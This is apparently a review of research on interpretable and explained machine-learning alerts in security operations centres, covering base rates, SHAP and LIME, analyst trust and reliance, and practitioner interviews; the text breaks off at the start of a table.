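# Interpretable Detection Models in Security Work: Explanations, Trust and Use by Analysts and End Users

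## Alerts, detection models and explanations

Interpretable detection models are machine-learning models that flag possible attacks on computer systems and whose reasons a person can inspect. Organisations use them, alongside models that are harder to interpret, to score logins, files, network connections and emails, and the software warns someone when a score is high enough. Many tools now display a reason with the warning, on the theory that people will handle it better if they can see why the model flagged something. Researchers have tested that theory on security analysts, who review warnings as part of their job, and on ordinary users, who see warnings as email banners or blocked web pages.

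### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and decides which alerts are real attacks. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, put the typical team at two to ten people, though some SOCs employ hundreds. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that many organisations hire an outside provider to cover nights or take the first look at each alert. Of the 444 practitioners surveyed, 79 per cent use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow.

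Computers, firewalls and applications log what happens on them, and detection software reads those logs and the traffic between machines to produce alerts. An intrusion detection system inspects network traffic, while endpoint detection and response software runs on individual laptops and servers. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers the logs and alerts in one place, where analysts can search them. Much detection still uses hand-written rules, such as one that raises an alert when a single address has many failed logins within a minute. Machine-learning models work alongside the rules. Some learn from past examples what attacks look like, and others learn what is normal and flag departures from it.

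The number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and used that server to probe other machines. A scan of at least 250 outside machines set off one alert, while 1,069 attempted web logins from the same server set off 1,069 alerts.

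SOCs commonly sort their analysts into three tiers, whose tasks *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by checking whether each one is valid, judging how serious it is, and either closing it as harmless or escalating it for investigation. Tier 2 analysts respond to incidents, connecting events across machines to work out what happened and who did it. Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that no alert has revealed, do forensic work and refine the detection rules.

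A needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time, whereas a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An attack that a Tier 1 analyst dismisses can therefore continue unseen. Analysts make this choice quickly. SANS calculates in its vendor-sponsored paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 750 hours of work, or nearly 94 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Some SOCs also judge their staff by how many tickets they close, which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe as a constant pressure in *99% False Positives*. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, in which a detection tool caught the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the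 alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

Unlike an analyst, an end user who opens an email and finds a banner reading "this message may be an attempt to steal your password" has no logs to search and no senior colleague to escalate to. Security is not their job, and they were probably trying to do something else. They can click, delete, report or ignore the message. They may only be able to believe or disbelieve an explanation that an analyst could check against the SIEM in a minute.

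### Why most alerts are harmless

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless events sends analysts about 109 alerts a day, about 100 of them false. The precision, meaning the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 9/109, or about 8 per cent.

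Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)]

With these numbers, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.00009, and the false-alert term in the denominator is 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The false-alert term is about eleven times as large, so it largely determines precision. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to about 9 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would raise it to 47 per cent.

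Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was the first to work out how the base-rate fallacy affects intrusion detection. In Axelsson's example, a small installation has 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught every intrusion would produce about 100 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson argued that people lose faith in an alarm well before 98 per cent of its alerts are false, and that a guard who sees mostly false alarms learns to ignore the true ones.

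Measurements from a working SOC support this arithmetic. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day for a team of nine. About 0.01 per cent were associated with successful attacks. The figures come from one unusually open research network and leave out alerts from individual machines, so the exact shares will not apply to a bank. False alerts were also not the only problem, as the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

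The base rate also affects how to read results for the newest tools, in which a language model searches the logs and triages alerts itself. Tsegai and colleagues gave such agents 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack. Five common ways of organising an agent each missed at least 40 per cent of the attack-related alerts. A design in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge a verdict missed 3.1 per cent, while escalating 18.4 per cent of all alerts. That works out to about a dozen wrong escalations among 1,022 harmless alerts, a little over 1 per cent. But attacks made up 18 per cent of the test set, more than a thousand times the share that Yang and colleagues measured. If the error rate held on a stream of 100,000 mostly harmless alerts a day, the system would send analysts more than a thousand false escalations daily.

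### False positives and benign triggers

The calculation above groups together all alerts that turn out not to be attacks, but analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm has no real security event behind it, while a benign trigger is a correct alert on behaviour that looks like an attack but has a harmless cause. Their example of a benign trigger is a rule that flags computers running a vulnerable version of Java. The rule identifies the version correctly, but the organisation has accepted the risk because an old system needs that version.

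One of the test cases of Moosmann and colleagues shows how much an analyst's assessment of alerts can depend on local knowledge. A company's own vulnerability scanner, running on schedule, probed other machines on the network as an intruder would and set off 15 alerts. The researchers rated the case as trivial for an analyst who looks the machine up in the company's equipment register and as worth pursuing for one who does not.

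Yang and colleagues classed 49 per cent of their alerts as benign triggers. Another 27 per cent were real attack attempts that failed. Neither group results from errors in interpreting the data, so a more accurate analysis of the same network traffic would not remove them. In such cases, the analyst lacks information from outside the alert, such as who owns the machine, what it is for, and whether anyone approved the change.

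A SOC can also write an exception into the rule so that the scanner never triggers it again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes this from triage because triage deals with alerts a rule has already produced, while an exception changes the rule permanently. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over the scanner also gets its exemption.

### Models that a person can read

An interpretable model is one whose own structure can be read as the reason for its output, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few points. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) class linear models and decision trees as white-box models in this sense, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) as black boxes. However, some studies in the survey replaced the names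 of the inputs with numbers, which makes even a simple model unreadable.

An additive model that scores logins to a payments system shows what reading a model means. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a login is malicious. A log-odds score of 0 means even odds, or a probability of 0.5. Negative scores mean that the login is probably harmless. The model starts from a base score and adds a fixed amount for each feature it finds:

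| Feature of the login | Contribution | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| Several failed logins, then a success | +2.1 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Country new for this account | +1.6 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Large transfer soon afterwards | +1.2 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Device that the company manages | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The total of 0.4 converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), about 0.60. If the tool's alert threshold is 0.5, this login triggers an alert. The contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in probability. The large transfer raises the probability by 28 percentage points in this case, from 0.43 to 0.71, but added to the base alone it would have raised it only from about 0.02 to 0.06. The model does no other calculation, so the table fully explains its output.

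### Explanations after the fact

Many detectors are not additive. A neural network may respond to combinations of features in ways that no short table captures. Nobody can read such a model directly, so engineers compute a post-hoc explanation, one worked out after the fact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler one to stand in for it. Their method, SHAP, produces a table like the one above for a model that is not additive.

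SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the features of the case one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the output. When features interact, these changes depend on the order. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score for a new country alone and 0.2 for a large transfer alone, but 2.8 for the two together. If the country comes first, it gets 0.4 and the transfer gets the remaining 2.4. If the transfer comes first, it gets 0.2 and the country gets 2.6. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving the country 1.5 and the transfer 1.3. These shares add up to 2.8, but an analyst who sees only them cannot tell that neither feature would have mattered much without the other.

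The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive scheme with three properties. The shares must sum to the model's output for that case, an absent feature must get no share, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof applies to the exact values, but the software estimates them by sampling, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The software must also estimate what the model would have produced without a given feature. A common shortcut treats features as independent, which they rarely are in login data, where a new country usually brings a new network provider with it.

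LIME, the other common method, makes many altered copies of the case, has the model score each one, and fits a small additive model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that under them the shares it assigns need not sum to the model's output. Measuring the errors of SHAP and LIME on real security models requires technical tests.

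### What the user sees

SHAP and LIME both produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the model's score and usually appear on screen as a ranked list or a row of bars. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a server log line that records a failed password for the non-existent user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. SHAP would give high values to the invalid user, the name "admin" and the address. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt came from inside the organisation, and the obvious next step is to find out whose machine it was. The attribution marks the address as important, but the analyst has to work out that next step.

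A confidence display shows the model's estimate of how likely an attack is, as a number, a bar or a colour. The figure depends on the model's training data, to which developers often add extra attacks because real ones are scarce. The base score of −4.0 in the login model implies that about one in 55 logins with none of the listed features is malicious. If the true rate in daily traffic were 1 in 10,000, the right base would be about −9.2. The same four contributions would then bring the total to −4.8, and the display should show less than 1 per cent instead of 60.

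A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another verdict. For the login, a familiar country would have lowered the score to −1.2, a probability of 0.23, and there would have been no alert. Removing either the failed logins or the transfer would also take the score below zero, so the designer must choose which counterfactual to show. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, built a version with sliders that let analysts change a value and see how the verdict changed. A counterfactual describes only the model's boundary, not whether the login is malicious, since an attacker can also log in from the victim's own country.

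A written rationale gives the reason in sentences. Rajhans used a fixed pattern of two or three sentences that go from an observation through the reasoning to a conclusion. For the login, it might read: "This account logged in from a new country after several failed attempts and then moved a large sum. This pattern is common when someone has stolen a password. The login is probably malicious." Language models now write such text easily, but the reason given may have had no influence on the score. Rajhans also tested a confidence bar that opens to show the written reasons, so an analyst in a hurry can read only the bar.

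A contextual explanation ties the verdict to local facts. For the same login, it might add that the account belongs to a finance manager whose calendar shows a trip to that country, that she makes a payment of this size every quarter-end, and that other analysts closed two similar alerts on her account last year. This information comes from outside the model, so the tool needs access to calendars, equipment registers and old tickets. A contextual explanation is the only one of these forms that directly addresses benign triggers, where the model has classified the login correctly and the question is whether the cause is harmless.

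### Trust, reliance and the four links

Trust is a user's attitude towards a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows or overrides the tool's advice. Reliance does not always match trust, since an analyst who doubts a detector may still follow it at the end of a long shift, and one who rates it highly may still check everything. Trust also changes with experience, and *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes it as a process that develops during investigative work.

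Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong verdict is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Rajhans argues that designers should aim for appropriate trust and that a good explanation will sometimes make its reader more sceptical. A higher trust score after researchers add explanations to a tool therefore does not by itself show that the explanations helped.

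Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. Of the 109 alerts in the earlier example, 100 are harmless. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 92 per cent of the time but miss all nine attacks, while one who escalated everything would catch every attack but pass on 100 false alerts. A study of reliance has to count both kinds of mistake and the time analysts spent avoiding them.

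An explanation helps in the way its designers intend only if it is faithful and the user understands it, uses it and makes a better decision as a result. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's output. Researchers can test it without human participants, for instance by changing the features listed in the explanation and checking whether the score changes. The login table is faithful by construction, but a SHAP chart for a neural network may not be, so its faithfulness needs to be tested.

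Testing whether people understand a model requires human participants. Researchers can ask users to predict what the model will do with a new case, or to explain in their own words why it flagged a particular case. A correct verdict is not enough evidence of understanding. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts at one European SOC six sets of real alerts from the analysts' own systems. The analysts made the right decision in 83 per cent of their answers, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause. The study was small and the analysts saw no machine explanations, but it shows that people can readily reach a sound decision without being able to explain it correctly.

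Use refers to what people do with an explanation. Even a good explanation has no effect if nobody opens it, and little effect if analysts read it and then disregard it. Software logs can record whether an analyst opened the explanation panel and for how long, but not whether its contents led the analyst to check the transfer or the calendar. Researchers therefore also watch people work or ask them to think aloud.

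Whether the decision improves is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires comparing people who see the alert and verdict with the explanation to people who see the same alert and verdict without it. Such studies are scarce. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and reported that only 14 per cent of the work that used explanations in security included a user study, although most of it aimed to help the people who use the model.

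## Theory: when an explanation can improve a decision

The argument for explaining alerts is that analysts who can see why a detector raised an alert will know when to believe it and when to overrule it. An explanation that only makes them agree with the detector does not achieve this.

### Matching trust to the tool

People misjudged automatic systems long before detectors came with explanations. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, and finds that people relied on them too much in some cases and too little in others. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

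Lee and See describe three aspects of how well a person's trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between the overall level of trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. An analyst has poor resolution if they trust a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. An analyst with high specificity might trust a detector's verdicts on office documents, doubt its verdicts on scripts, and doubt both in the week after the company moves to a new network.

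Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They suggest showing users how the machine has performed in different situations, revealing its intermediate results, or simplifying the algorithm. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes work better than a more capable one that users cannot judge. This is the usual argument for interpretable models.

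Good calibration alone does little to help an analyst decide on a single alert. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time, and an analyst who knows this follows its advice on a random 90 per cent of alerts and rejects it on the rest. The analyst will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, which is worse than always following the detector. To beat the detector, the analyst has to know which alerts it gets wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

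### The reliance formula

Take an analyst who must either close or escalate an alert, and a model that recommends one or the other. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its correct advice that the analyst follows, and r the share of its wrong advice that the analyst overrides. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always gives the right decision, so:

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

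Under-reliance is then 1 − a, and over-reliance is 1 − r. The table uses illustrative values for 1,000 alerts and a model that is right on 900 of them.

| Condition | a | r | Correct advice overridden (of 900) | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 100 | 0.900 |
| Analyst, no explanation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 135 | 60 | 0.805 |
| Analyst, persuasive explanation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 45 | 80 | 0.875 |
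| Analyst, discriminating explanation | 0.93 | 0.60 | 63 | 40 | 0.897 |

The persuasive explanation makes the analyst agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right. Accuracy rises by seven points because the model is right nine times in ten. But the analyst now accepts 80 of every 100 model errors instead of 60, and is worse at telling good advice from bad. Without an explanation, the analyst follows correct advice 25 percentage points more often than wrong advice. This gap shrinks to 15 points with the persuasive explanation and grows to 53 with the discriminating one.

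Whether persuasion helps depends on the model's accuracy. Here the explanation raises a by 0.10 and lowers r by 0.20, so it helps only if 0.10p is greater than 0.20(1 − p), which requires the model's accuracy, p, to be above two-thirds. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time, the same explanation would lower the team's accuracy by two percentage points.

None of the three analysts beats the model alone. An analyst does so only by correcting more errors than they introduce, so (1 − p)·r must exceed p·(1 − a). If p is 0.9, r must be more than nine times 1 − a. An analyst who overrides 7 per cent of correct advice must therefore catch more than 63 per cent of the model's errors, and one who overrides 15 per cent cannot beat the model even by catching every error.

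Accuracy also weights a missed attack and a needless escalation equally. Suppose the model recommends closing all 1,000 alerts, and its 100 errors are attacks. Compared with no explanation, the persuasive explanation then prevents 90 needless escalations but lets 20 more attacks through, so it does net harm if a missed attack is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless escalation. If a missed attack is six times as bad, the total harm, measured in needless escalations, is 303 with the discriminating explanation, 495 with none, 525 with the persuasive one and 600 for the model alone, which is the most accurate option in the table. At a hundred to one, escalating all 1,000 alerts would do the least harm, but few SOCs have the staff to do that.

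The result reverses for alerts that the model recommends escalating, where extra agreement with the model means fewer missed attacks but more wasted time. A tool that gives persuasive reasons only for "attack" verdicts is therefore much safer than one that also gives them for "harmless" verdicts.

Real values of a and r can be close to the unhelpful ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The questions had more than two possible answers, so participants who rejected a wrong suggestion could still answer wrongly. The same is true of an investigator choosing among several accounts of how an intruder got in. In such cases, the formula overstates the benefit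 of overriding the model.

Counting agreement as reliance also gives the tool credit for agreement that would have happened anyway. An analyst who had already decided to close an alert is not relying on a model that recommends closing it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a stricter framework, by Schemmer and colleagues, that records the person's decision before and after the advice. It measures how often people who started wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started right reject wrong advice.

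There is a limit to how high r can go. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications on which a model gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by strategy instead, so that deferring is appropriate when the model is more likely to be right than the person. An analyst who sees only login records faces the same problem with two logins from a new country, one by a thief and one by a traveller.

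### What the argument assumes

The argument for explanations is roughly that the detector makes some mistakes the analyst could catch, and that the explanation of a mistaken verdict looks different from the explanation of a correct one. The analyst reads the explanation, notices the difference, and knows enough to make the right decision instead.

Any of these can fail. If the analyst and the detector misjudge the same alerts, the analyst cannot correct the detector's mistakes. Mistaken verdicts often come with sensible reasons, as Fok and Weld point out. The login model described earlier, for example, would list the same features for the traveller as for the thief. A model can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, and a careful reader may then reject it. When a bad reason exposes a bad verdict, the reader has to work out the answer from scratch and has saved no time. A banner that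 mentions a forged sender address will give little help to someone who does not know what one looks like.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a more general limit for an ideal reasoner who sees a case's features and the model's prediction and draws every valid inference from them. An explanation computed only from those features and that prediction cannot improve this reasoner's expected performance, because it gives them no new information. So such explanations can only help people who lack the time, attention or skill to get the same information from the data themselves.

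That covers most analysts, so SHAP charts can still be useful despite the proof, but their value lies in saving effort. The limit does not apply to contextual explanations, because a calendar entry or a change request is not among the detector's inputs and can improve even an ideal reasoner's decision if they did not already have it.

Guo and colleagues use the proof to build a test that developers can run before recruiting participants. They calculate how much better the best possible decision-maker would do with the case data than with the base rate alone. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. For a treatment decision based on hospital records and chest X-rays, the difference was about 25 per cent of the base-rate score. They also measured how much information about the patient each explanation contained by itself. Examples of similar patients contained more than LIME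 or SHAP, but all of them contained much less than the full data.

### Checking must be cheaper than redoing the work

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the tool also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

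Most explanations in the research literature do not let a reader verify the model's answer. Highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive does not show that the review is positive, because its last sentence may give the opposite verdict. A highlighted sentence can be enough to verify an answer if, for example, it comes from a trusted encyclopedia and gives Einstein's birthplace. The form of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader can use it to check the answer.

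Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether a person and model together beat either one alone. The team beat both in all five results with verifiable explanations. In the other 24, it failed to do so in 21, including one on fraud detection, and in the remaining three it did as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and only five were.

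Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking a tool's answer against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer when checking is not worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. When the AI was wrong, its suggested path went through a wall.

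In small and medium mazes, drawing the path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis. People who got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") over-relied as much as those who got no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In one version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

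These mazes are close to a best case, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. Security verdicts are seldom so easy to check, and when they are, the check often works in only one direction. If a detector flags a file because it is an exact copy of known malware, an analyst can confirm the match in seconds, but the absence of a match does not show that a file is safe. Fok and Weld notice the same asymmetry in mazes, where a bad path does not prove that no good path exists. An approved change request is one of the few things that can similarly support a verdict of "harmless", provided the analyst can confirm that the approved person did the work.

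On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model to help with a single decision. Fok and Weld argue that even an explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer is useful if the person can check the answer with it. A perfectly faithful list of a large model's weights is useless if nobody can check anything with it. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, when analysts are learning where a detector tends to go wrong, and for the engineers who have to repair it.

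More recent work adds two qualifications. First, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people treat advice from chatbots, concludes that citing sources makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. It also reports that general warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes did not change how people took diagnostic advice, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which apply Lee and See's idea of specificity, improved reliance in three domains. Second, in the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), reducing the effort of verification did not stop a group from drifting into over-reliance, because its members still copied colleagues who did not check, but making checks visible to others did. The simulation uses no data from real workplaces,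 but the conditions that led to over-reliance resemble those in a SOC where everyone can see how fast colleagues close tickets but not what they looked up first.

### Explanations that mainly raise agreement

The rival account is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test, with 1,626 online participants, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They pointed out that explanations had seemed to help in earlier studies where the model alone would have done better than the person and model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the model 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the model was about as good as people: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions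 from the American law school admission test.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the model 0.84. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 0.89, higher than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 0.88, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, explanations also gave no significant gain over showing confidence alone, and explanations written by human experts did no better. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's chosen answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, as in the persuasive row of the table.

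Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who learned to rely on the model less. In the written comments that the team analysed, only 17 participants, about 5 per cent, described using the explanations to check the model's reasoning.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people did much worse with wrong AI advice than with no AI. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. On questions where the simulated AI was wrong, people with no AI named the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the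 drop in accuracy came from the explanations and how much from the advice itself.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried to make people think before agreeing with the AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. These designs cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent and raised accuracy on questions the AI got wrong from 8 to 27 per cent, still well below the 49 per cent of people working alone. Overall accuracy was the same as with ordinary explanations. Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A SOC that chose its tools by analysts' preferences could therefore end up with one with which they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

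In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), pushing people to disagree by having an AI play devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while an ordinary AI that made recommendations did the opposite. In the formula, both designs mostly traded a against r. An AI that offered analysis without a recommendation reduced both kinds of error, but only when the AI's performance was low.

Explanations raise trust more readily than they improve judgement. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. In the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanation interfaces improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, which partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. Higher trust also went with less under-reliance, but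 the increase in over-reliance cancelled this benefit.

The verification account and the agreement account can be reconciled. Reading a written argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to skip the check and agree. Explanations may help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones when they are easy to check, but otherwise they raise agreement. For any detection tool, the practical question is therefore whether its explanations are easy to check, and most feature attributions seem not to be.

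### The experimental record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies that used different measures, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). On tasks where people chose between fixed options, as in triage, the second comparison gave g = −0.27. Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

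Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study used the same design on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it. If so, analysts should help most on alerts that depend on local knowledge, and an ordinary user who overrules a good phishing filter will often make the decision worse.

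Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

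That finding is weaker support for explanations than it sounds. The comparison was exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The analysis also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it applies more to language-model assistants than to conventional detectors. Most importantly, a persuasive explanation can also produce a gain over people working alone when the model is good. In the formula's example, persuasion raised accuracy from 0.805 to 0.875 even though more of the model's errors got through.

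The same analysis found that dividing the work between person and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and with better results relative to whichever of the two performed better alone (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In a SOC, the detector might judge what the traffic shows while the analyst finds out who owns the machine and whether anyone approved the activity.

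## Interviews and surveys: what practitioners say they need

Analysts already do the part of triage that needs local knowledge, and in interviews they ask for tools that would make that part quicker. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what practitioners want, but the researchers almost never measured anyone's decisions, so the studies are weak evidence of what helps.

### Complaints about alarms

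Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise an alert when nothing has happened. Only two used machine-learning tools, so the complaints are mostly about hand-written rules.

Some detection rules were too broad. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called "drop table", which is also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale therefore set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query. Other rules were secret. An incident responder said that vendors often describe a rule in one sentence without disclosing its logic, and had little respect for the resulting alarms. Analysts had a higher opinion of alarms that combined several sources under rules they had designed themselves for their organisation.

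Many alarms also came without context. One practitioner investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Another was misled when a network fell silent on a Friday, because the customer had a different working week. Explaining the detection rule would not have settled either case, since both depended on facts about the customer.

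Outside providers have the most trouble getting this context, since they see only what the customer agrees to share. At one SOC, some network diagrams were classified, so analysts could not see them. Some providers' analysts also forwarded almost every suspicious alarm because they feared fines or looking incompetent, and explanations would do little to change that.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a good alarm is reliable, explainable, analytical (it supports the analyst's own questions), contextual and transferable (it adapts to a new organisation). They did not build or test a tool with these properties.

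Not all practitioners see false positives as a serious problem. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. But one of Alahmadi's interviewees said 99 per cent of alarms were false positives.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a false positive. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of that 99 per cent were benign triggers, which people may or may not include. Tuning may explain some of the rest, because all of Kokulu's participants corrected false alarms as they met them and may have been describing a queue they had already cleaned up. One manager warned that tuning out every false alarm would also remove some real ones.

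Kokulu's participants complained most often that they could not see the whole network and the devices on it, a problem that 71 per cent of analysts and 60 per cent of managers mentioned. Alahmadi's interviewees described much the same lack of context. In 2026, Moosmann and colleagues still listed an older complaint, the overwhelming number of false alarms, among analysts' known difficulties.

### Reactions to explanations

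For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues recruited 18 people in 2021 and 2022 and asked them directly about machine learning. They described four kinds of explanation to the participants and asked whether each would help.

| Explanation | Example given | Thought it would help (of 18) | Had met it before |
|---|---|---|---|
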